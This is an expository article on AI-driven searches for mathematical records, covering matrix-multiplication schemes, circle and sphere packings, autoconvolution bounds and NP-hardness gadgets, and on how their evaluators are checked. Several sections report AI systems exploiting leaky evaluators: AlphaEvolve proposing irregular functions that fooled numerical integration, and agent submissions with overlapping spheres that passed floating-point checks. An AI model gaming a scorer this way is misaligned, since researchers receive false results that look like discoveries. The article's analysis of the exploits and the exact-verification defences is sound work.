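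Each of Strassen's products fills an array of the same shape. The number in a cell is the coefficient of the A entry in the product, times the coefficient of the B entry, times the product's coefficient in the C entry. In the cell for a11, b22 and c12, for example, p1 contributes 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, p2 contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the other five contribute 0. The total is 0, which is correct because a11·b22 is not a term of c12. The algorithm is correct exactly when the seven arrays add up to the tensor in all 64 cells.

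An array built in this way from three lists of coefficients is a *rank-one* term, and a set of such terms that adds up to the tensor is a *decomposition*. Each term requires one multiplication, so finding a faster algorithm of this kind means finding a decomposition with fewer terms. The smallest number of terms in any decomposition is the tensor's *rank*.

Strassen's formulas always keep the A factor on the left and the B factor on the right, so they still work when the entries are matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Applying the formulas to the blocks takes seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49.

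Other shortcuts lack this property. For ordinary numbers,

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each entry of a 4×4 product needs two of these mixed products, or 32 in all. The products a₁a₂ depend only on the row of A and the products b₁b₂ only on the column of B, so each kind adds eight more. The total is again 48, but the identity requires b₂a₂ = a₂b₂, which fails when the entries are matrix blocks. Novikov and colleagues note that such methods do not correspond to decompositions of the tensor and cannot be applied recursively. AlphaEvolve improved the record for methods that can be applied recursively.

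### Rounding the search's output

For 4×4 matrices the tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain 1. Each term of a decomposition has 48 coefficients, so a decomposition with 48 terms has 2,304 unknown numbers. Numerical methods start from random values, measure how far the sum of the terms is from the tensor, and repeatedly adjust all the values a little to reduce that error.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program of this type to improve. The evaluator ran each evolved version from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of terms it reached and how often it reached that number. Over 15 successive changes, the LLMs added a penalty for large coefficients, another for coefficients far from whole numbers or halves, and random noise to help the program escape dead ends.

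A small error does not show that an exact solution is nearby. Suppose the aim is to compute a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ with two multiplications. Let p = a₁b₁ and q = (a₁ + εa₂)(b₁ + εb₂), where ε is a small number. Then

(q − p)/ε = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + εa₂b₂.

Choosing a smaller ε can make the error arbitrarily small, but never zero. No other pair of products works exactly either. Each product would have to be a combination s·a₁b₁ + t(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) of the two outputs, and this factors into a single product only when t = 0. Both products would then be multiples of a₁b₁, which cannot give the second output. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) call the number of terms that suffices for such approximations the *border rank*, which can be smaller than the rank.

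AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds the real and imaginary parts of every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half before judging a decomposition. For example, 0.4998 + 0.5003i becomes 0.5 + 0.5i. Rounding can ruin a decomposition, so the evaluator checks that the rounded version matches the tensor in all 4,096 cells. This check involves no further rounding, because the real and imaginary parts of the product of three rounded coefficients are always multiples of one eighth, which computers store exactly.

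The evaluator is therefore sound but incomplete. It would reject an approximation to a valid decomposition whose exact coefficients include thirds or square roots. Rounding to simple fractions worked here, but it does not work for some other problems, including the sphere arrangements in the next section.

### Why 4,096 equations cover every matrix

Multiplying out the brackets in the 48 products turns each entry of the result into a sum of terms of the form coefficient × a × b, where a is an entry of A and b is an entry of B. Each of the 16 entries in the result has a coefficient for each of the 256 possible pairs of a and b, which gives 4,096 coefficients to compare with the definition of matrix multiplication. If they all match, the algorithm and the definition are the same expression written in two ways, so they give the same answer for every pair of complex matrices, just as (x + y)²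 equals x² + 2xy + y² for every x and y.

*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) checks a later 48-term scheme, found by Li, Wang and Hu, whose coefficients depend on a parameter t. All 4,096 equations hold with t left as a symbol, so one check covers an infinite family of algorithms.

The proof also extends to larger matrices. When n is a power of 4, two n×n matrices can be multiplied by splitting each into 16 blocks, applying the 48-term scheme to the blocks, and computing each block product in the same way. If the method is correct for blocks of size n/4, the identity makes it correct for size n. With n = 4^k, this takes 48^k multiplications, which equals n^(log₄48), or about n^2.793. Strassen's method takes n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807. The additions do not change these exponents, because combining the blocks of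 an n×n matrix takes only on the order of n² additions. For n = 4,096, the new scheme uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

### Other schemes with 48 and 47 products

Igor Kaporin published a 48-term scheme for complex matrices in 2024, although Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve as the first method to find one. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) shows that the two schemes differ in an important way.

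Any scheme can be rewritten by using the fact that, for invertible matrices U, V and W,

(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹.

Applying the scheme to the two matrices in brackets and then removing U and W⁻¹ gives AB. These steps together form a new scheme with the same number of products but different coefficients. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a choice of U, V and W that removes every complex number from AlphaEvolve's scheme and leaves only fractions. Moran and colleagues proved that no such change can make Kaporin's scheme real or give AlphaEvolve's scheme only whole-number coefficients. An unrelated 48-term scheme with whole-number coefficients might still exist.

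In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a scheme with 47 products, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, a cell that should contain 0 may contain 2 or −4, because every even number counts as 0. The scheme would fail the same check in ordinary arithmetic.

| 4×4 scheme | Products | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 64 | all the number systems below |
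| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | all the number systems below |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Kaporin (2024) | 48 | complex numbers, with no real equivalent |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | any system in which 2 has an inverse |

In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Dumas and colleagues still give 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve also lowered the number for 13 other matrix shapes, for example from 93 to 90 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the existing 23.

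### Whether 48 is the minimum

All these counts are upper bounds on the rank, and the 4,096 equations contain no information about shorter schemes. A simple lower bound is 16. The 16 entries of the result are independent of one another, and fewer than 16 products cannot be combined into 16 independent outputs. Markus Bläser proved a better one, which *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) gives for multiplying an l×m matrix by an m×n matrix with n ≥ l ≥ 2:

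rank ≥ lm + mn + l − m + n − 3.

For two 4×4 matrices, this lower bound is 33. A scheme with 40 products would contradict neither the bound nor anything AlphaEvolve found.

It is hard to prove that no shorter algorithm exists, even for smaller matrices, although researchers have done so for some short sorting programs. For 2×2 matrices, Shmuel Winograd proved that Strassen's seven products are the minimum. For 3×3 matrices, *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (2026) puts the rank, meaning the minimum number of products, between 19 and 23. The newer lower bound of 21 applies only to arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

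Agarwal checked one member of the 48-term family and proved that any shorter complex scheme must differ from it in at least 13 of its 48 terms. Replacing 12 or fewer terms in a single step therefore cannot shorten it. A 47-term scheme that differs in 13 or more terms might still exist, and the result gives no new lower bound on the rank.

The *exponent* of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows for very large matrices. It is the smallest number such that, for any ε > 0, two n × n matrices can be multiplied with at most about n^(ω+ε) operations when n is large. The 48-term scheme shows that ω is at most 2.793, but by 2025 mathematicians had already proved an upper bound of about 2.3713. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) describes how OpenAI then lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, for complex matrices, and extends the result to every field.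 Doğan and colleagues give another proof for every field and have formalised it in Lean.

OpenAI's original argument did not include explicit algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs them. Like Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's algorithms, each one recursively applies a fixed identity for multiplying v×v block matrices with r products, and log_v r can be as close to 9/4 as desired. The identities came from a mathematical argument, so no search through candidate coefficients was needed.

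On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint that argues for the matching lower bound, which would make ω exactly 9/4. A machine has checked only part of the proof, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A 4×4 scheme with r products gives an exponent of log₄r. If the proof holds, this exponent cannot be below 9/4, so r must be at least 4^(9/4), or about 22.6. This would rule out schemes with 22 products, but Bläser's bound already rules out 32.

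### Rounding errors and speed

The identity holds in exact arithmetic, but most computers multiply matrices using numbers with a limited number of digits, and rounding can make Strassen's formula for c12 give the wrong answer. Let a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 100,000,000. With seven significant digits, b12 − b22 = −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000, so p1 = −100,000,000. Since p2 = 100,000,000, the computer returns c12 = p1 + p2 = 0. The ordinary definition returns the correct value, 1.

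Schemes that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can differ in how much error they accumulate. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, searched among the equivalent forms of their earlier scheme for one with smaller errors. They compared upper bounds on the largest error in the result, which grow as a power of n. The power depends on whether the bound measures the input matrices by their largest entry or by the square root of the sum of all their squared entries:

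| Scheme | Inputs measured by largest entry | Inputs measured by sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | n^3.585 | n^2.772 |
| 48 products, 2025 version | n^4.085 | n^2.628 |
| 48 products, 2026 version | n^3.605 | n^2.335 |

Strassen's method has the better bound on the first measure and the 2026 version on the second. In experiments with random matrices, the 2026 version was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods tested.

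Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program either, because the scheme also needs additions. Strassen's formulas use 18 additions, and with full recursion they take about 7n^2.807 operations in total to multiply two n×n matrices. The 2026 version uses 284 additions and other simple operations for each 4×4 step, and takes about 9.875n^2.793 in total. Because of its larger constant, it needs fewer operations than Strassen's only when n exceeds about 11 billion. Dumas and colleagues also give a version that first converts the matrices to a different basis, which lowers the constant to 7.

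These totals ignore the time a processor spends moving data, and Moran and colleagues note that algorithms with better exponents are often slower in practice. In a separate result, AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup of a matrix multiplication program used in training Gemini. Novikov and colleagues explain that this gain came from a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller pieces that suit the hardware.

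## Sphere arrangements and inequalities: when the evaluator uses rounded numbers

AlphaEvolve could round its matrix multiplication coefficients to halves and whole numbers and then check them exactly. Many problems in geometry and analysis don't allow this, because the best solution may have coordinates that no finite decimal can express. Computers usually store such numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in double precision, the standard format). The evaluator's score is then also approximate, and the search may favor solutions that score well only because of the error.

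### Circle packing and the cost of a tolerance

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to place 21 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Two circles don't overlap if their centres are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. But in double precision 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a strict test would reject two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 that touch exactly. Programmers often avoid this problem by using a *tolerance*, accepting overlaps up to some tiny size.

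A tolerance can create a false record. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) lists a record of 2.365832255 for this problem, against 2.365832133 for AlphaEvolve, a gap of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If an evaluator tolerated overlaps of 10⁻⁷, anyone could add 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ to every radius in AlphaEvolve's packing. Touching circles would then overlap by 10⁻⁷, and the sum of the radii would grow by 21 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁶, which is more than eight times the gap, without any circle being moved. Nothing suggests that the real record arose this way. It appeared on EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents submit solutions to open problems. The platform requires a minimum improvement for each new record, partly to rule out changes that reflect only floating-point differences.

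If no circle overlaps another, or extends outside the rectangle, by more than τ, then subtracting τ from every radius makes the packing valid. For 21 circles, this lowers the sum of the radii by 21τ. When τ = 10⁻⁷, that is enough to bring the inflated packing back below AlphaEvolve's score. With τ = 10⁻¹², the sum falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so a real improvement of 10⁻⁷ would remain.

The check itself can also avoid rounding. Every floating-point number is exactly equal to some fraction, and the condition

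(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A program that calculates with fractions can therefore decide it exactly.

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, describes a small system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrote a program for packing circles into a unit square. A separate checker, which shared no code with that program, allowed no tolerance, recomputed the sum of the radii and shrank the circles slightly. The system beat the old records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114 by 2.4% to 5.4%, margins far too large to come from rounding. Packomania, a public database of packings, accepted the results.

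These packings are valid, but the old records were evidently weak, since Sander's simple starting program had beaten all ten before the LLM changed anything. Sander's system found no improvement for 26 or 32 circles, two cases where AlphaEvolve had set records.

### The kissing number in dimension 11

The *kissing number* of a dimension is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In the plane it is 6, which you can check by placing coins around a coin. Isaac Newton and David Gregory disagreed in 1694 about whether it was 12 or 13 in three dimensions, and no one proved Newton's answer of 12 until 1953. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

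An arrangement is either valid or not, so Georgiev and colleagues scored arrangements with a continuous loss to give AlphaEvolve partial credit. They fixed the number of spheres and placed every centre at distance 2 from the origin, so that each sphere touched the central one. Each pair of spheres whose centres are a distance d < 2 apart adds 2 − d to the loss, and an arrangement is valid if its loss is exactly zero.

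A computed loss of zero doesn't prove that the spheres don't overlap, because the computer rounds distances. In double precision, the largest number below 2 is about 2 − 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If two centres are 2 − 10⁻¹⁷ apart, the computer stores the distance as 2 and computes a penalty of zero, although the spheres overlap. With more digits, the same error still occurs, but only for smaller overlaps. Georgiev and colleagues say that a loss below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for them to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one with some simple mathematics.

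The tool is a short lemma. If a finite set of points doesn't include the origin, and every two points in it are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin, then the kissing number is at least the number of points.

To prove it, take two of the points, x and y, at distances a and b from the origin, with a ≥ b. The assumption gives

|x − y|² = a² + b² − 2x·y ≥ a², so 2x·y ≤ b² ≤ ab.

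Since x·y = ab cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, cos θ is at most 1/2. If we move both points along their directions to distance 2 from the origin, the square of the distance between them becomes 4 + 4 − 8 cos θ, which is at least 4. The new centres are therefore at least 2 apart, so the unit spheres around them don't overlap.

The lemma doesn't require the points to be at the same distance from the origin, so their coordinates can be rounded. Multiplying the coordinates of an approximate arrangement by a large number and then rounding them to whole numbers makes all the squared distances whole numbers, which a computer can compare without error.

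Five circles around a circle make a small example. The corners of a regular pentagon with radius 10 round to

(10, 0), (3, 10), (−8, 6), (−8, −6), (3, −10).

Their squared distances from the origin are 100, 109, 100, 100 and 109. The smallest squared distance between two of them is 137, from (3, 10) to (−8, 6). Since 137 is greater than 109, the lemma proves that the kissing number in the plane is at least 5.

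The same method cannot prove that it is at least 6. Six circles fit around a seventh with no room to spare, so six points that satisfy the lemma must form a regular hexagon, and no regular hexagon has whole-number coordinates. The check is sound but incomplete, and rounding works best when the spheres have some room to move.

In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve found 593 suitable points with whole-number coordinates. Confirming them takes 175,528 comparisons between pairs. The proof does not use the loss of 10⁻²⁰, which only indicated that a proof was within reach. In principle, a small enough loss would itself prove that a valid arrangement of 593 spheres exists, because without one the loss could not fall below some positive minimum. But nobody has shown that this minimum would be above 10⁻²⁰.

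The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov set the previous record of 592. In HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news article from a Finnish research institute, he called the lower bound in dimension 11 "still quite weak" and expected it to go well beyond 600. Agents on EinsteinArena reached 604 in April 2026, and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25-31* (2026) still listed that as the record in September.

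An arrangement can score well without being valid. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that the breakthrough submission contained slightly overlapping spheres, and that the platform's staff had to improve the evaluator overnight because double precision was no longer enough to judge the entries. They eventually raised its precision to 80 digits. For 594 spheres, one agent replaced the penalty with a smoother function and cut the loss from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, which was still not a proof. The agent then noticed that the products x·y for pairs of centres were nearly all close to simple whole numbers such as −2, 0 or 1. It made them exact, and the evaluator could then certify the arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the same step worked up to 600 spheres, and how a search through a larger class of exact coordinates led to 604.

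All these results are lower bounds, and Georgiev and colleagues had no method for using AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper bounds. The best upper bound for dimension 11 in their 2025 table is 868, so the kissing number in that dimension is between 604 and 868.

### Why step functions have exact scores

Some problems ask for a function, and an evaluator can't check all of its infinitely many values. Choosing the right kind of function can reduce the check to a finite one.

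Suppose two random numbers between −1/4 and 1/4 are independent and have the same probability density f. The density of their sum is the *autoconvolution* of f,

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx.

The *first autocorrelation problem* is to find how low the highest point of this density can be. It comes from the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Let C₁ be the largest number such that the peak is at least C₁ for every choice of f. If f is uniform, the density of the sum is a triangle with a peak of 2, so C₁ is at most 2. The peak for any other choice of f is also an upper bound on C₁.

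A *step function* is constant on each of n intervals of equal width. Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, explain why this makes the peak easy to find. Two steps of equal width combine to give a triangular tent, and the autoconvolution is a sum of such tents at evenly spaced positions. Between neighbouring positions it is a straight line, so its highest value must occur at one of them. For steps with heights v₀, …, vₙ₋₁, which need not be scaled to make a probability density, the score is

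2n × maxⱼ (Σₖ vₖ vⱼ₋ₖ) / (Σₖ vₖ)².

With three steps of heights 5, 3 and 2, the five sums to compare are 25, 30, 29, 12 and 4. The score is 6 × 30/10² = 1.8, so three whole numbers are enough to prove that C₁ is at most 1.8. The maximum over the grid in this calculation equals the maximum over all t, so no other values of t need to be checked.

Longer lists of steps have brought the bound down further:

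| Source | C₁ is at most |
|---|---|
| An explicit formula, once conjectured to be optimal | 1.5708 |
| Matolcsi and Vinuesa (2009) | 1.50992 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 1.5032 |
| TTT-Discover (2026) | 1.5028629 |
| EinsteinArena (May 2026) | 1.5028609 |

AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after the researchers told it about an existing optimisation method, and its intermediate solutions scored 1.5053 and 1.5040. The last improvement in the table is only 2 × 10⁻⁶, but this is still far larger than double-precision rounding errors. Anyone who doubts the score can also treat the heights as fractions and recompute it exactly. Crmarić and colleagues cite work by Kevin Russell that uses exact arithmetic to re-evaluate four published constructions for problems of this type.

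No construction can raise the lower bound, which has stayed at about 1.28.

In a related problem, a plateau in the scores was misleading. The problem is to determine how flat an autoconvolution g can be, measured by the ratio ∫g² / (max g × ∫g), which would be 1 if g equaled its maximum wherever it was not zero. AlphaEvolve raised the best known ratio to 0.961 with a 50,000-step function, and by 14 November 2026 other searches had raised it to 0.96366. Later that month, Crmarić and colleagues proved that the ratio can come as close to 1 as desired, so the earlier records were correct lower bounds but a poor guide to the answer. OpenAI's models found the proof, and Lean has verified it. The construction also explains why the searches stalled, since its explicit example with a ratio above 0.99 has more than 10^(10^26) steps.

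### Impossibly high scores from numerical integration

Georgiev and colleagues were less careful about the type of function on the first problem they tried. The aim was to make

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)²,

as large as possible. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve "always eventually figured out a way to cheat", they report, by proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores.

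They don't give the function, but a simple example shows how such an exploit can work. Suppose a program estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by sampling the function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function |sin(10πx)| is zero at all these points, so the program returns 0, while the true integral is 2/π, or about 0.64. An error like this in the denominator of the score can make the score arbitrarily large.

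The researchers knew these scores were impossible because mathematicians had already proved that the true ratio never exceeds 0.411. A known bound helps detect exploits, but only those whose scores exceed it. A function with a true ratio of 0.35 and a computed ratio of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery, since the best known value at the time was about 0.37.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and a fixed step width. The integrals would then be finite sums, so the search could not exploit what a function does between sample points. But this restriction can exclude good solutions. The function behind a later record for this problem has a block only 10⁻¹⁰ wide that contains about 40% of its total area. Steps of a practical fixed width can approximate that block only coarsely, and an evaluator that samples the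 function on an ordinary grid could miss it.

### Positive at every grid point

The positivity test that AlphaEvolve exploited was a *leaky verifier*, in Georgiev and colleagues' words, because it covered only selected points. Consider

p(x) = (x − 0.35)² − 0.001

on the interval from 0 to 1, with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The lowest values found are at 0.3 and 0.4, where p = 0.0025 − 0.001 = 0.0015. The function passes every test, but p(0.35) = −0.001. A grid with spacing 0.01 would catch this function and miss (x − 0.355)² − 0.00001. Every grid has such a function, and a search will tend to find it whenever dipping below zero between the tests improves the score.

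*Interval arithmetic* can cover the gaps. It replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it, and it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that rounding errors can't push the true value outside. For any x between 0.3 and 0.4, x − 0.35 is between −0.05 and 0.05. Its square is between 0 and 0.0025, and p(x) is between −0.001 and 0.0015, so the evaluator can't confirm that p is positive. For the function

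q(x) = (x − 0.35)² + 0.001,

the same steps give a range from 0.001 to 0.0035. This proves that q is positive at every point between 0.3 and 0.4.

The result depends on how the formula is written. If q(x) is multiplied out to x² − 0.7x + 0.1235, the range becomes −0.0665 to 0.0735, because the method treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary separately. This range is still correct but too wide to be useful. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces narrows the range.

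Interval arithmetic also usually can't prove that two touching unit spheres don't overlap. Their centres are exactly 2 apart, and an interval computed with rounding will normally extend a little to either side of 2, however many digits the computer uses. The proof requires exact arithmetic or a lemma that leaves room for rounding error.

For polynomials there is an exact method that uses only fractions. On an interval, any quadratic can be written as

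β₀(1 − s)² + 2β₁s(1 − s) + β₂s²,

where s runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. If none of the three coefficients is negative, the polynomial can't be negative anywhere on the interval. For q between 0.3 and 0.4, the coefficients are 0.0035, −0.0015 and 0.0035, which settles nothing. Halving the interval gives 0.0035, 0.001 and 0.001 on the left and the same numbers in reverse on the right, which proves that q is positive on both halves. This is the *Bernstein form*, and it exists for polynomials of every degree.

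Chen and Gu (2026), in *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant*, used it on the problem where AlphaEvolve had cheated. Their function, the one with the very narrow block, also has a polynomial ramp followed by a flat section, all with coefficients that are exact fractions. Proving a bound at every shift t from 0 to 1 requires only proving inequalities for a few polynomials of degree at most 21. Their certificate divides the intervals into 20 pieces, and all the Bernstein coefficients on every piece are non-negative. The proof doesn't rely on sampling or a tolerance.

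The result is a ratio of 0.41037, compared with 0.39921 for the earlier certified bound that Chen and Gu cite. The proved upper limit is 0.41077, so the ratio can improve by at most 0.0004. Lean has checked the function's properties, including the bound at every shift. Chen and Gu prove on paper the last short step, from a function with these properties to the constant.

### A fast score and a slow final check

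Exact arithmetic is slow, partly because fractions tend to get longer with every operation, and a search may need to score millions of candidates. A common compromise is to score candidates with a fast approximate evaluator during the search, then check the winner with an exact one. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) describes arrangements found partly by local search and then checked pair by pair using whole-number arithmetic.

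Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used floating-point numbers with a slower one that used fractions, on problems where the goal is to make a function's last change of sign come as early as possible. The fast evaluator was leaky, meaning it could accept invalid functions, and the slower one was more reliable. Accuracy is especially important in a related problem, where a single function that meets certain sign conditions gives an upper limit on the density of every sphere packing in its dimension. An evaluator that missed a change of sign there could accept a function that gives a false limit.

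A final check keeps invalid results from being published, but it can't supply a valid one if the search spent its time on exploits. Such a check would have rejected all the irregular functions that AlphaEvolve proposed, leaving the researchers with no new bound. Restricting the search to step functions prevents the exploit during the search.

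## Hardness proofs and Kakeya sets: from a finite check to a theorem for all sizes

A generate-and-evaluate loop can only test finite objects, but it has contributed to theorems that cover infinitely many cases. One way is to put a better finite object into an existing proof, as FunSearch did with its admissible sets and AlphaEvolve did in proofs about the limits of efficient algorithms. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve instead found a pattern that held in the cases tested, and the general statement still needed a proof.

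### What a hardness factor means

*MAX-4-CUT* is the problem of colouring the vertices (points) of a graph with four colours so as to *cut* as many edges (lines) as possible, where an edge is cut if its ends have different colours. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none has been found despite decades of work. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

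Researchers therefore look for efficient algorithms that come close to the maximum. Colouring the vertices at random cuts three quarters of the edges on average, and the best efficient algorithm guarantees about 85.7% of the maximum. A *hardness factor* limits what any such algorithm can guarantee. If the factor is 0.9883, guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the maximum on every graph is NP-hard. A smaller factor is a stronger result because it rules out more algorithms.

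*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to lower the best hardness factor for MAX-4-CUT from 0.9883 to 0.987. The improvement is small, but it applies to every efficient algorithm and to graphs of unlimited size, so no evaluator could have tested it directly.

### Turning an equation into a small graph

To prove a hardness factor, researchers translate a problem already proved hard into the new one. One such problem concerns lists of equations of the form x + y + z = t modulo k. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from lists in which hardly more than 1/k of them can, where 1/k is the fraction that random values satisfy on average.

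A *gadget* is a small graph that replaces one equation. Three of its vertices stand for the variables x, y and z, and their colours stand for the variables' values. A useful gadget allows a larger cut when the equation holds than when it fails.

Ni (2026), in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut...*, gives a gadget for three colours that has only four vertices. The vertices for x, y and z form a triangle, and three parallel edges connect each of them to a fourth vertex, q. That makes 12 edges. Once x, y and z have colours, q takes whichever colour cuts the most edges:

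| Colours of x, y and z | Triangle edges cut | Edges cut at q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Exactly two the same | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| All different | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Modulo 3, three values add up to 0 exactly when they are all the same or all different. The largest cut therefore has 9 edges if x + y + z = 0 and 11 edges otherwise. There are only 81 ways to colour four vertices with three colours, so a computer can confirm this instantly.

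### The 19-variable gadget

AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 vertices, which Nagda and colleagues call variables. Three stand for x, y and z, and 12 are *auxiliary* vertices like q, which belong to only one gadget. The other four are *global* vertices, which all the gadgets in the final graph share. Swapping two colours throughout a graph doesn't change the cut but can change which equations hold, so the global vertices show which colour stands for 0, which for 1, and so on. The gadget has 52,941 edges, with up to 1,429 between the same two vertices.

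The proof needs three facts about this gadget:

- If the equation holds and the global vertices have the colours 0, 1, 2 and 3, some colouring of the auxiliary vertices cuts at least 49,535 edges.
- If the equation holds, no colouring cuts more than 49,538 edges, whatever colours the global vertices have.
- If the equation fails, no colouring cuts more than 48,681 edges, whatever colours the global vertices have.

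The lower limit of 49,535 needs a witness for each of the 16 ways the equation can hold. The two upper limits are "for all" claims, but they cover at most 4^19 (about 275 billion) colourings, so they can be proved by checking every one. The upper limits must hold for any colours on the global vertices because a colouring need not match the vertices' intended meaning. For example, it might give all four the same colour.

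Now take a list with equal numbers of equations for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and replace every equation with a gadget. The versions for different t differ only in the order of the global vertices. If nearly all the equations can hold at once, some colouring cuts nearly 49,535 edges per gadget on average. If hardly more than a quarter can hold, then about a quarter of the gadgets can reach 49,538 and the rest cannot exceed 48,681. The average is then at most about

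(49,538 + 3 × 48,681)/4 = 48,895.25.

The ratio of 48,895.25 to 49,535 is about 0.9871. If an efficient algorithm always reached a higher fraction of the maximum, it would cut more than 48,895.25 edges per gadget whenever nearly all the equations can hold. A cut that large is impossible for the other kind of list. We could therefore use the size of the algorithm's cut to distinguish the two kinds, which Håstad proved is NP-hard.

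Checking the gadget does not depend on the number of equations, so the conclusion holds for lists of every length. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) call this *lifting* in *AI as a research partner*: a better finite structure improves the universal theorem as long as it fits the rest of the proof.

The theorem still depends on the parts of the proof that AlphaEvolve did not touch, including Håstad's result and the averaging argument. Because the gadget is published, readers can also use it to check the theorem's statement in the paper. That statement contains two fractions, 0.9349 and 0.9238, whose ratio is 0.988. Recomputing the factor from the gadget gives 0.987, so the mistake is in the printed fractions and not in the result.

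### Evolving the checking code

Trying every colouring is reliable but slow, because each extra vertex multiplies the work by four. Nagda and colleagues needed to score many large gadgets, so they also had AlphaEvolve improve the checking code. It scored each version of the code by the largest graphs it could handle in an average of one second. The final version for four colours uses *branch and bound*, which colours the vertices one at a time and abandons a partial colouring if no completion could beat the best cut found so far. On graphs with 19 vertices, it was 10,000 times as fast as an already optimised brute-force program.

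A search for fast checkers can easily produce one that is fast because it skips necessary work. The researchers compared each version's answers with known answers on graphs from 20 random models, and asked a separate LLM whether the code was correct. Each test, used alone, let incorrect checkers through. For graphs too large for brute force, the "known" answers came from earlier evolved checkers. The researchers also read the final code themselves.

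None of this proves that the fast checker is correct for every gadget, and an error could have led to a false theorem. If the checker missed the best colourings and reported an upper limit of 48,000 for equations that fail, when the true limit is 48,681, the hardness factor would appear to be about 0.977. The search would also favour gadgets that triggered such errors.

The researchers therefore rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force code, so the theorems do not depend on the fast checker. At the speeds they report, brute force would need about three hours for a gadget that the fast code checks in a second, which is practical once the search is over.

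### A better proof with smaller gadgets

For MAX-3-CUT, the same problem with three colours, AlphaEvolve's gadgets gave a factor of 55/57 (about 0.965), which was weaker than the 16/17 (about 0.941) that Austrin, O'Donnell, Tan and Wright had proved in 2012 with a more specialised method. Nagda and colleagues expected that beating AlphaEvolve would generally require such methods.

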